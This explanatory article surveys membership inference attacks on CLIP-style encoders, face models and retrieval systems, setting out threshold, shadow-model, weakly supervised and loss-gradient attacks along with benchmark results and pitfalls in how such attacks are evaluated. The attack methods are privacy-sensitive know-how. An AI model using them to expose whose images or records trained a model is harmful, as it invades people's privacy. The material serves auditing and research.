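# Membership inference attacks on image retrieval and multimodal embedding systems

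## How image retrieval and embedding models work, and what membership means

Image retrieval means finding the images in a large collection that best match a query. The query can be a line of text or another image, such as a photograph of a face. Most current systems use an embedding model, a neural network that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers (its embedding) and gives related items similar embeddings. Developers train these models on very large sets of images, often from the web, and the trained model can retain information about particular images in that set.

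A membership inference attack uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given item was in its training set. Items in the set are called members, and all others are non-members. The word "attack" comes from computer security, though the person running the test may be a photographer or a regulator with a legitimate complaint. A related attack tests whether an item is in the collection that the system searches, which is a separate store of images that need not overlap with the training set.

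### From a photograph to a ranked list

When Nuuly, a clothing rental company, finds a garment without a tag on its warehouse floor, a worker photographs it and a search tool looks for it in the company's catalogue. *Building with Gemini Embedding 2* (Löber, Loher et al., 2026) presents the tool as an example of what a Google embedding model can do. The tool's steps are typical of image retrieval.

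The photograph goes first to an encoder, the network that computes the embedding. Gemini Embedding 2 outputs 3,072 numbers by default, though developers can cut the vector to 1,536 or 768 to save storage. The catalogue images must already have passed through the same encoder, and their vectors are stored in an index. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's popular software for building and searching such indexes. Given a query vector, Faiss returns the *k* stored vectors nearest to it. It can compare the query with every vector in the index, but that is too slow on large collections, so it also offers faster, approximate methods that miss a few neighbours.

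"Nearest" needs a measure, and a common one for embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Here $a\cdot b$ is the inner product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) and $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. If the encoder's outputs all have length 1, the cosine is the inner product. The system sorts the catalogue by cosine, and the worker looks through the top of the list. Löber and colleagues report that Nuuly's Match@20 accuracy (roughly, how often the right garment is among the first 20 results) rose from 60% to nearly 87% with the Gemini encoder.

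The encoder and the index are separate. Faiss does not compute embeddings, and an encoder can run without a database. Douze and colleagues describe an "embedding contract" between the two, in which the encoder's developers train it so that distances between embeddings are meaningful for the task, and the index finds neighbours under the agreed distance. A company can therefore use an existing encoder and fill the index with images that the encoder's developers never had.

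Other systems differ in what they take as a query or what they do with the results. A face matcher stores one or more embeddings for each enrolled person and compares a new face with them. A text-to-image search has a second encoder for the words of the query. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system gives the items it retrieves to a generative model as context for its answer. *ImageAuditor* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where those items are images. A user types a request, the system fetches the images whose embeddings best match it, often one to three, and the generator uses them to draw a new picture or answer a question.

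### How the encoders are trained

Most encoders behind text-to-image search descend from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) first tried to train a network to predict the words of an image's caption, but found that this scaled badly. They switched to an easier task, in which the model receives a batch of images and their captions and only has to match each image with its own caption. This is contrastive learning, which pulls matching items together in the embedding space and pushes others apart.

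Take a batch of *N* image–caption pairs. For pair *i*, let $v_i$ be the embedding of the image and $t_i$ the embedding of the caption, each scaled to length 1, so that $v_i\cdot t_j$ is the cosine similarity between image *i* and caption *j*. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) sets out the loss, the quantity that training reduces, in two halves. One half runs from image to text:

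$$\mathcal{L}_i^{I\to T}=-\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i\cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

The other half runs from text to image, and holds the caption fixed while the sum goes over the images:

$$\mathcal{L}_i^{T\to I}=-\log\frac{\exp(t_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(t_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

The full loss is the average over both directions and all pairs, which is why it has the name symmetric:

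$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mathcal{L}_i^{T\to I}+\mathcal{L}_i^{I\to T}}{2}$$

The fraction inside each logarithm is the correct partner's share of the total score. If an image were equally similar to all *N* captions, the share would be 1/*N* and the loss would be log *N*. As the image's similarity to the correct caption increases relative to the others, the share approaches 1 and the loss approaches zero.

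The remaining symbol, $\tau$, is the temperature, a positive number that sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but not below 0.01. If the right caption has similarity 0.3 with an image and a wrong one has 0.2, the right caption's term in the sum is about 4 times as large as the wrong one's at a temperature of 0.07, and about 22,000 times as large at 0.01.

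Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch contained 32,768 correct pairings and over a billion incorrect ones. They trained on 400 million pairs from the internet and went through the full set 32 times. The only augmentation (a random change to the image) was a random square crop. They judged that, with so much data, overfitting was "not a major concern". Overfitting means that a model fits its training items much better than new ones. Most membership inference attacks rely on detecting this difference, so they test that judgement.

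Some contrastive encoders train on images alone. The training program makes two altered copies of each image, pulls their embeddings together, and pushes the embeddings of copies of different images apart.

Systems that match faces or recognise pedestrians across surveillance cameras use metric learning, which trains a model to place images of the same person close together. *User-Level Membership Inference Attack against Metric Embedding Learning* (Li, Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes two standard losses. A contrastive loss takes two photographs at a time and reduces the distance between their embeddings if they show the same person, or increases it if they do not. A triplet loss takes an anchor photograph, another of the same person and one of somebody else, and moves the anchor's embedding towards the first and away from the second. Recent face models mostly use angular-margin losses, which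 enforce a gap between the angles of different people's embeddings. *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition Models* (Öztürk and Marcel, 2026) explains that during such training a classification layer sorts embeddings among the known identities, and that developers discard this layer afterwards. They deploy the encoder, which typically produces 512 numbers per face and has to work on people who were never in the training set.

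### Three membership questions

Suppose a photographer has put a portrait of a woman on a public website. The classic membership question is whether this particular image was in a certain encoder's training set. To answer it, the tester needs to have the image.

The woman herself is more likely to care whether *any* photograph of her was in the training set. This is identity-level membership (Li and colleagues call it user-level), and testing for it does not require the tester to have the training photographs. Li and colleagues give the example of a surveillance camera whose operator keeps retraining a model on its footage. An outside auditor has no practical way to obtain those frames, but can easily take new photographs of the person. A good identity-level test should therefore classify a photograph that was never in the training set as a member if other photographs of the same person were,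 although this would be an error in a test for a particular image.

Membership can also refer to the searched database, in which case the question is whether a particular image, such as a portrait, is among those the system can retrieve. The encoder's weights do not help answer this. Zhang and colleagues point out that attacks on training data rely on traces of memorisation in a model's weights, whereas an image in an external database can affect the output only if the system retrieves it. The tester therefore has to get the system to retrieve the image, or show that it does not.

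The answers are independent. An online shop may index the portrait with a standard CLIP encoder whose training set never contained it. If the encoder did train on the portrait, deleting the portrait from the shop's index does not change the encoder. A police force can enrol a man's face in a matching system whose training data never included him, and the system will still find him. A search hit is therefore evidence about what is in the database, but almost none about what was in the training data.

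### Shadow models, and why they do not carry over

*Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than a hundred papers, traces membership inference to genomics, where Homer and others showed that published summary statistics could reveal whether a particular person's genome was in a dataset. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) brought it to machine learning. It attacked classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed list of classes and output a probability for each, called confidence values. A classifier often behaves differently on its training records than on new ones, most simply by being more confident.

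Shokri and colleagues trained "shadow models" that imitate the target to learn how a model's outputs differ between records it trained on and records it did not. The attacker first collects data that resembles the target's training data, or synthesises it by altering random records until the target classifies them with high confidence. They warned that this synthesis may not work for high-resolution images. The attacker then trains each shadow model on a known part of the data, queries it with its training records and an equal number of other records, and labels the outputs "in" or "out". A classifier called the attack model is trained on these labelled outputs to distinguish the two groups. Finally, the attacker queries the target with the record in question and gives the output to the attack model, which predicts whether the target trained on that record.

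The method worked well on the models of the time. Against classifiers trained on 10,000 shopping records, its median accuracy was 94% for those built with Google's commercial service and 74% for those built with Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. However, some of the other targets were easy to attack. One image classifier was right on only about 20% of new images, a sign of severe overfitting.

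Some images are easy for any model, whether or not it trained on them, so later attacks account for how easy each item is. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, train shadow models with and without the item, record the loss on that item in each group, and check which group the target's loss fits better. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions (2026)* still describes this Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, as the leading method for attackers who see only outputs and can tolerate very few false alarms. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models (2026)* lists among LiRA's assumptions a substantial number of shadow models and detailed knowledge of how the target's developers trained it. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, put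 the usual number of shadow models in the hundreds and offer a method that needs less than 5% of the computation.

None of this applies directly to an encoder. It outputs a vector without confidence values, and there is no correct label to compare the vector against. Even the loss is hard to use, because CLIP's loss for one pair depends on the other captions in its batch.

One workaround is to train a classifier on top of the encoder and attack the classifier. *EncoderMI* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) tested this under conditions that should have favoured the attacker, using encoders trained on only 10,000 images for 1,600 passes. An attack in the style of Shokri and colleagues, on a classifier that used the encoder's embeddings, reached 55.1%, 54.3% and 47.3% accuracy on three image datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Using the embeddings directly gave at least 88.7% accuracy on the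 third dataset, which shows that the embeddings contained information about membership and that the classifier's outputs had lost nearly all of it.

Shadow models are also harder to train at CLIP's scale. An attacker can afford hundreds of them for a classifier of small images, but each shadow model of CLIP would need a training run on data that resembles OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs. Hardly any photographer or data protection office could pay for even one such run.

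### What attackers see and know, and why they look

Hu and colleagues divide attacks by the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access, including to the model's weights and the intermediate values it computes for an input. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. For retrieval systems, the black-box category is too broad to be of much use on its own because the outputs differ so much. Google's embedding service returns the whole vector. *SearchFacesByImage*, an operation in Amazon's face recognition service on AWS, returns matching faces from a collection with a similarity score for each, but no embedding. A RAG system may return only a generated picture or a paragraph of text. A black-box attack that needs embeddings therefore cannot run against a service that shows only a ranked list, unless the attacker has some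 way to reconstruct the missing distances.

What the attacker knows in advance also matters. Liu and colleagues vary whether the attacker knows the kind of data in the training set, the encoder's architecture and the training algorithm, which gives eight combinations. Öztürk and Marcel add a "grey-box" level for face models, where the attacker has the embeddings plus two settings of the training loss, as happens when developers publish their training configuration. For database attacks, Zhang and colleagues assume by default that the attacker can run the system's own embedding model. This is fairly realistic, since most such systems use a public CLIP variant and name it.

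People run these tests to intrude on privacy, to audit models, and to check protections on their own models. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a certain disease, learning that somebody's record was in the training set reveals the diagnosis. Liu and colleagues imagine hospitals that share an encoder and pry into each other's scans. As examples of auditing, they cite Twitter, which asked the face search company Clearview to stop taking images from its site, and the US Federal Trade Commission, which ordered the company Ever to delete models built on users' data without authorisation. Öztürk and Marcel mention deletion requests under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, where a person or a regulator wants to verify whether a model trained on that person's data. Developers also attack their own models to check how much they need a protection such as differential privacy, or how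 well it is working. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one training item can change the model.

An intruder and an auditor can use the same procedure but tolerate different mistakes. Wrongly accusing a company is a serious problem for an auditor, and Liu and colleagues concede that results like theirs may lack formal guarantees.

### How to score an attack

Nearly every attack produces a score for each item, and the attacker labels the item a member when its score passes some threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that pass, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that pass. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

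AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, summarizes an attack's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Öztürk and Marcel prefer AUC because they want to know how far members and non-members differ overall, and it suits that purpose.

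Carlini and colleagues object to AUC as a measure of danger. An attack that identifies one member in a thousand with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC barely above 0.5, yet it completely exposes some people. An average score can also make an attack look more dangerous than it is. On an image classifier with 92% test accuracy, they ran a simple attack that calls an item a member if the model's loss on it is low. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable. They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate (TPR) at a low, fixed false positive rate (FPR). For instance, TPR at 1% FPR is the share of members an attack catches when its threshold wrongly flags 1% of non-members.

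Both numbers depend on which non-members the experimenter picks. If the non-members come from a different source than the members, the score may mostly reflect the difference between the sources (distribution shift) rather than whether the model was trained on an item.

Even an accurately measured TPR at 1% FPR is easy to misread, because experiments usually have equal numbers of members and non-members, and real candidate sets do not. Suppose an attack with 10% TPR at 1% FPR is run on 10,000 candidate images, of which 100 (1%) are members. It flags 10 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so about 9% of the 109 flagged images are members. In a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, about 91% of the flagged images would be members.

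In general, if a fraction $p$ of the candidates are members, the share of flagged images that really are members is

$$\frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

An auditor seldom knows $p$, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues report the two rates separately. They also recommend false-positive rates well below 1%, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. If the attack in the example kept its 10% TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, it would flag about 10 non-members and 10 members, so about half the accusations based on it would still be wrong.

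## Image–caption similarity as a sign of membership in CLIP

The simplest membership test for CLIP uses the quantity that training raises, the cosine similarity between an image and its caption. Ko, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large-Scale Multi-Modal Models*, proposed this test as a baseline and named it the Cosine Similarity Attack. The attacker sends the model an image $x$ and its caption $y$, receives both embeddings, and calls the pair a member if

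$$\cos\big(f_{\text{img}}(x),\,f_{\text{txt}}(y)\big)>\kappa$$

Here $f_{\text{img}}$ and $f_{\text{txt}}$ are the two encoders and $\kappa$ is a threshold the attacker picks. The attacker does not need the model's weights, architecture or training method, but does need the caption, because CLIP trains on image–caption pairs. A photographer who wants to check whether a portrait was in the training data has to know the text that accompanied it on the web, which is usually the alt text (the description a page supplies for readers who cannot see the picture).

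### Why training raises the similarity

Write $s_{ij}=v_i\cdot t_j$ for the similarity between image *i* and caption *j* in a batch, and $q_{ij}$ for caption *j*'s share of image *i*'s total score. The share of the correct caption, $q_{ii}$, is the fraction inside the logarithm of CLIP's loss. Differentiating the image-to-text half of the loss gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial s_{ii}}=-\frac{1-q_{ii}}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial s_{ij}}=\frac{q_{ij}}{\tau}\quad (j\neq i)$$

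Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which raises the similarity of correct image–caption pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. Only members of the training set get this update, once in every pass through the data.

The push weakens as the match improves. Suppose an image has similarity 0.2 with each of the 32,767 wrong captions in one of OpenAI's batches, and the temperature is at its minimum of 0.01. If the right caption has similarity 0.3, its share is about 40% and the push is still at 60% of its maximum. At 0.35, the share is 99% and the push falls to about 1% of its maximum. The loss depends only on differences between similarities, so adding the same amount to every similarity in the batch leaves it unchanged, and a low loss does not guarantee a high similarity.

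A bigger problem for the attacker is that training also raises the similarity of pairs outside the training set. A model that has learned what a lighthouse looks like will give a high score to a new photograph of a lighthouse with an accurate caption. The attack can use only the extra similarity that a pair gains from its own presence in the training set. Gomez (2026), in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, derives an upper bound on the average of this extra similarity:

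$$\Delta_N\le\frac{2\,\eta\,T\,L}{\tau N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training pairs, $T$ the number of passes through them, $\eta$ the size of each training step, and $L$ a limit on how fast the similarity can change with the weights. The reasoning is that one pair contributes only $1/N$ of the update in each of the $T$ passes. With everything else fixed, a dataset a hundred times larger should leave a gap a hundred times smaller. The proof is only a sketch and assumes a single update per pass over the whole dataset. Gomez argues that training in batches changes only the constants.

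### What shadow models would cost

The threshold attack uses the same threshold for every pair, however easy the pair is to match. Ko and colleagues show examples of non-members with similarities above 0.3, which the attack wrongly flags as members. LiRA would correct for this, but it needs shadow models. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) follows the usual set-up for small image classifiers, in which the attacker trains 256 shadow models and each item is in the training data of half of them.

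The computing time needed to do this for CLIP can be estimated from *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), which reports the training time for a family of open CLIP models. Their ViT-B/32, one of the smaller models, took 8,912 GPU-hours for 32 passes over 400 million pairs. At that rate, 256 shadow models would take about 2.3 million GPU-hours, more than twice what Cherti and colleagues used for all the models in their study. For the larger ViT-L/14, the total would be about 12 million. Newer chips would not make this much more practical. Gomez trained a mid-sized model on 400 million pairs in about 70 hours with 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and 256 such runs on the same machines would take about two years.

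The attacker would also have to copy the target's training procedure, which OpenAI did not fully disclose for CLIP. Ko and colleagues call shadow training prohibitively expensive for CLIP, whereas their threshold attack took 11 minutes.

### How well the threshold works

Ko and colleagues attacked OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, because the original CLIP paper leaves out details of the training algorithm. Three of their target models were trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image–caption pairs from the web, and three more on Conceptual 12M (CC12M), which has about 12 million pairs.

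The threshold attack had an AUC between 0.746 and 0.788 on the LAION models. The paper's abstract describes this as "over 75% membership identification accuracy", but the figures are AUCs. Accuracy depends on a particular threshold, and Ko and colleagues explain in the appendix that they could not compute it for this attack.

The attack did much worse when it had to avoid false alarms. At a 1% false-positive rate it found 7.2% of members for ViT-B/32 and 4.9% for ViT-L/14, although ViT-L/14 had the highest AUC. Low rates like these are what two heavily overlapping bell curves would produce. If member and non-member similarities both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, then, as Gomez notes,

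$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta_N}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An AUC of 0.746 corresponds to a gap of slightly less than one standard deviation. With that gap, a threshold that only 1% of non-members pass would catch about 8% of members, close to the observed 7.2%. The loss-threshold attack that Carlini and colleagues ran on a classifier had the same weakness.

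Combining the similarity with its change on altered copies of the image helped a little, but the true-positive rate stayed below 10%.

### Learning from images that cannot be members

An attacker can rarely confirm that an image–caption pair was in a model's training data, but can sometimes rule it out. OpenAI published CLIP in January 2021, so a photograph that first appeared on the web in 2023 cannot have been in its training data. Ko and colleagues' weakly supervised attack relies on such known non-members.

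The attacker first collects a set of such sure non-members, gets their embeddings from the target model, and computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their image–caption similarities. The next step needs a large pool of pairs whose membership is unknown, such as older material from the web. From this pool the attacker takes every pair with

$$\cos\big(f_{\text{img}}(x),\,f_{\text{txt}}(y)\big)\ \ge\ \mu+\lambda\sigma$$

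and labels it a presumed member. The constant $\lambda$ sets how unusual the similarity has to be. At $\lambda=0.5$, the value that Ko and colleagues recommend, about 31% of non-members would pass if their similarities were normally distributed, so many of the labels are wrong.

The attacker then trains a classifier to tell the presumed members from the known non-members. The classifier takes the image and caption embeddings as input (1,024 numbers in total for ViT-B/32), whereas the threshold attack uses only the cosine similarity between them. To test a new pair, the attacker gets its embeddings from the target model and passes them to the classifier. The whole procedure took 26 minutes.

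| Training set | Image encoder | Threshold: AUC | Threshold: TPR at 1% FPR | Weakly supervised: AUC | Weakly supervised: TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/32 | 0.746 | 7.2% | 0.920 | 72.1% |
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/16 | 0.759 | 7.6% | 0.935 | 73.8% |
| LAION-400M | ViT-L/14 | 0.788 | 4.9% | 0.941 | 76.1% |
| CC12M | ResNet-50 | 0.665 | 2.2% | 0.795 | 37.2% |
| CC12M | ResNet-101 | 0.685 | 3.6% | 0.817 | 40.3% |
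| CC12M | ViT-B/32 | 0.696 | 4.0% | 0.793 | 33.1% |

The weakly supervised attack finds far more members than the threshold attack at a 1% false-positive rate, and performance at such low rates matters most to an auditor. Among 10,000 candidate images of which 100 are members, the threshold attack on the LAION-trained ViT-B/32 would flag about 7 members and 99 non-members. The weakly supervised attack would flag 72 members and also 99 non-members. Its accuracy is less striking, at 78% to 81% on the LAION models and 70% to 71% on the CC12M models.

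### How much the similarity threshold contributes

Ko and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5. They also tried a version with no similarity threshold, which took pairs from the pool at random and labelled them all members.

| How presumed members were chosen | Wrong labels among them | LAION ViT-B/32: TPR at 1% FPR | LAION ViT-B/32: accuracy | CC12M ResNet-50: TPR at 1% FPR | CC12M ResNet-50: accuracy |
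|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 37.5% | 69.7% | 73.9% | 31.3% | 66.3% |
| λ = −1.5 | 37.2% | 68.1% | 74.2% | 36.4% | 67.0% |
| λ = −0.5 | 34.9% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 37.0% | 69.5% |
| λ = 0 | 32.9% | 71.1% | 80.3% | 34.6% | 68.6% |
| λ = 0.5 | 29.9% | 65.0% | 80.8% | 30.4% | 70.3% |
| λ = 1.0 | 26.4% | 63.0% | 79.0% | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.6% | 53.8% | 78.1% | 19.5% | 65.3% |

(The 65.0% at $\lambda=0.5$ matches a run with 30,000 sure non-members. With 70,000, the rate was 73.4%.)

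Raising the threshold $\lambda$ gives cleaner labels but lowers the true-positive rate. Ko and colleagues explain that a high $\lambda$ leaves too few presumed members, and that these differ from members with ordinary similarities. Accuracy behaves differently because it depends on a fixed cut-off in the classifier's output. When a low $\lambda$ mislabels many non-members as members, the classifier predicts membership more often for members and non-members alike. In one comparison, lowering $\lambda$ to −1.5 raised the number of correctly identified members from 18,121 to 18,814 but cut correctly identified non-members from 13,423 to 10,632.

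The random version is the most revealing. It found 69.7% of the members of the LAION-trained ViT-B/32 at a 1% false-positive rate, more than the recommended threshold did with the same model. A little algebra shows why this is possible. Let $m(z)$ and $n(z)$ be the probability densities of members and non-members at a given pair of embeddings $z$, and let $a$ be the fraction of presumed members that really are members. A classifier that separates presumed members from sure non-members as well as possible ranks pairs by

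$$\frac{a\,m(z)+(1-a)\,n(z)}{n(z)}=a\,\frac{m(z)}{n(z)}+(1-a)$$

This rises whenever $m(z)/n(z)$ rises, so the wrong labels weaken the contrast without changing the order. The formula holds only if the wrongly labelled pairs resemble the sure non-members, as they do when the attacker picks at random. The attack therefore barely depends on the similarity signal that Ko and colleagues built it on. It needs a pool with many members and a consistent difference, whatever the cause, between the embeddings of members and non-members.

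### Membership or origin

Ko and colleagues took non-members from other datasets rather than from photographs published after the models' release. For the LAION models, the members came from LAION and the non-members from CC12M, its smaller predecessor CC3M, and MSCOCO, a research dataset with captions written by crowd workers. For the CC12M models, the members came from CC12M and the non-members from LAION, CC3M and MSCOCO. The researchers compared web addresses and simplified captions to remove pairs that appeared among both members and non-members. They defend the design as a simulation of a real attacker, who would also have to collect non-members from elsewhere. They also wanted to attack the real OpenCLIP models, which were trained on all of LAION, so there were no unused LAION pairs for comparison.

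Gomez objects that these collections differ in image resolution, caption style and subject matter, so an attack can score well by recognising which collection a pair came from. This would explain why the classifier also identifies members whose similarity is unremarkable. Ko and colleagues attribute this result to features that members share at every level of similarity, but features that LAION pairs share would have the same effect.

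A related problem for the threshold attack is that LAION's creators used CLIP similarity to select the dataset's pairs. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) describes running an existing CLIP model on every candidate pair and dropping those with a cosine similarity below 0.3. The members therefore had high image–caption similarity before OpenCLIP's training began, and another CLIP model is likely to score them highly whether or not it trained on them. Such filtering is common. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) lists a cut-off of 0.28 for the English part of LAION's larger successor, and about the same for the benchmark DataComp, whose filtered dataset keeps the top 30% of a pool of web pairs.

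In *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026) test membership inference on the image generator Stable Diffusion with 6,400 members and 6,400 non-members. They match the two groups on CLIP image–text similarity so that this similarity alone should not separate them.

The CC12M results suggest that the filter affected the threshold attack. CC12M is about one thirtieth the size of LAION-400M, so by Gomez's bound a pair's presence in the training set could matter far more. The attack should therefore be easier, yet it was harder, with an AUC of 0.665 to 0.696. Ko and colleagues suggest that the CC12M models may overfit more, although overfitting normally helps an attacker. The filter is a better explanation, because LAION's high-similarity pairs were non-members in this experiment and worked against the attack. The AUC was still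 above 0.5, which could reflect some memorisation or simply a model's better fit to the kind of data it trained on. Training details also matter, since the attack reached an AUC of 0.786 on a second ResNet-50, which Ko and colleagues trained on CC12M themselves for their defence tests.

Using photographs taken later would not necessarily solve the problem, since pictures from 2023 show products and events that no picture from 2020 could. A classifier that learned these differences would flag older pictures that the model never trained on, and an auditor would wrongly accuse the developer. In Ko and colleagues' main test, every member came from LAION and no non-member did, so a classifier that recognised only LAION's style would have scored just as well as one that detected training. Gomez repeated the attacks with members and non-members from a single source to find out whether they detected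 training or only LAION's style.

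## What remains when members and non-members come from the same source

It should be impossible to tell members from non-members in a membership test without querying the model. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to do this on eight published tests, seven built from text and one from captioned images. They used "blind" classifiers, which look only at the items. Such a classifier can do better than chance only if the member and non-member sets differ in some way unrelated to training (distribution shift). On all eight tests, the blind classifiers beat the best published attack that queried a model.

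One of these classifiers counts the words in each text, ignores their order, and learns which words are more common among members. Researchers train it on 80% of the labelled items and score it on the rest. A real attacker would not have those labels, so the classifier serves only as a check on the test data. Gomez ran it on the test that Ko and colleagues had used for CLIP, with members from LAION and non-members from three other collections. It reached an AUC of 0.984 from the captions alone and identified 96.0% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Ko and colleagues' weakly supervised attack had reached at most 0.941 and 76.1%. Some of that attack's success may still come from CLIP having been trained on the members, but this test cannot measure how much.

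Careful matching does not reliably solve the problem. The researchers who built LAION-MI, a set of captioned images, wanted non-members that resembled LAION's pairs. They took pairs from LAION's multilingual collection, dropped the less attractive images, and machine-translated the captions into English. They then kept a subset that a classifier could barely tell from members on average. Das and colleagues still found strings of up to five characters that were much more common among members. For example, some of LAION's original captions contain a stray Cyrillic letter or a non-breaking space, which almost never appear in the translated ones. Such strings identified 8.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 2.5% for the best published attack.

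Small gaps in time also create detectable differences in the data. Scientific papers posted in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain terms such as "GPT-4".

### A benchmark from one shuffled collection

Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks on models trained on a random part of a larger collection, so that the unused part supplies the non-members. For images, they suggest CommonPool, the web collection behind the DataComp benchmark. Gomez used CommonPool to build CLIP-MIA-Bench, published in 2026.

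Gomez started with a list of about 1.3 billion image–caption pairs and could still download about 80% of them. Every image went through the same processing, which shrank it to at most 512 pixels on its longer side and blurred any faces. Gomez then kept the 40% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity, about 400 million. This filter applied equally to members and non-members, whereas LAION's similarity filter had favoured members in Ko and colleagues' test.

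The pairs were stored in shuffled order in files of 10,000. Gomez set aside 26 files as non-members before training, trained on 40,000 others, and afterwards picked 26 of the training files as members. The test has 27,000 members and 27,000 non-members, and about 200,000 more of each are available for developing attacks. The blind classifier scored 0.501 on this data, close to chance, as expected when members and non-members come from the same source.

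The largest model otherwise performs like an ordinary CLIP model. It averaged 56.3% on 38 standard tasks, nearly the same as OpenAI's CLIP and the LAION-trained OpenCLIP model of the same design.

| Attack | LAION against other collections: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | CLIP-MIA-Bench: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind (captions only) | 0.984 | 96.0% | 0.501 | 0.98% |
| Similarity threshold | 0.759 | 7.6% | 0.511 | 1.07% |
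| Similarity with altered copies | 0.790 | 9.2% | 0.513 | 1.00% |
| Weakly supervised | 0.935 | 73.8% | 0.501 | 0.88% |
| Dropout | 0.983 | 90.3% | 0.526 | 0.60% |
| Loss and gradient | 0.888 | 83.7% | 0.534 | 1.75% |

(Both tests attack a ViT-B/16 model trained on about 400 million pairs.)

Among the published attacks, the weakly supervised attack declined the most. At a 1% false-positive rate, it had found 73.8% of members, but it found only 0.88% when members and non-members came from the same source, slightly fewer than random guessing would. It also did worse than the similarity threshold it uses to pick its presumed members. These results are what one would expect if its classifier had mainly learned to recognise LAION data.

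The dropout attack switches off a random 20% of the network's units, computes the image–caption similarity, and averages the result over 50 repetitions. Researchers use such methods to spot inputs unlike a model's training data. Gomez included the attack to see whether that ability improves scores on the LAION test, not because it was meant to detect whether a model had trained on a given input. It beat every published membership attack on that test.

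Gomez writes that only the loss-and-gradient attack stayed significantly above chance on the matched data, with an AUC of 0.534 ± 0.006. But if the other intervals are about as wide, the dropout attack (0.526) and the two similarity attacks (0.511 and 0.513) were also significantly above chance. The test is large enough to detect very small effects. The similarity attacks probably detect some effect of training, but one far too weak for an auditor to use.

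The similarity threshold worked much better on models trained with less data. Gomez trained two smaller models with the same settings, and the threshold's AUC was 0.941 for the model trained on 4 million pairs, 0.625 at 40 million and 0.511 at 400 million. All three models went through their data 32 times. An encoder that a company trains on a few million product photographs could therefore leak membership badly, even though CLIP models at OpenAI's scale hardly do. Ko and colleagues trained models on CC12M's 12 million pairs, which is between the two smaller sizes, so part of their AUC of about 0.68 may have come from real membership leakage.

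The benchmark's blurred faces make it a poor test of whether CLIP has memorized people. A random split of web data can also put copies of the same picture in both groups, which makes those non-members look like members. A larger training set is likely to contain copies of more held-out pictures, so duplicates could explain some of the decline with scale.

### Using the loss and its gradient

The loss-and-gradient attack is Gomez's own. It computes CLIP's loss for a pair, and also how strongly that loss would change if the pair's embeddings moved. In the notation used earlier, where $q_{ij}$ is caption *j*'s share of image *i*'s total score, differentiating the image-to-text half of the loss gives

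$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_i}{\partial v_i}=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\sum_j q_{ij}\,t_j-t_i\Big)$$

The sum is an average of all the captions, weighted by how well each matches the image. As the correct caption's weight approaches 1, the average approaches $t_i$ and the gradient shrinks to zero. Gomez expects training pairs to be closer to that state than new pairs.

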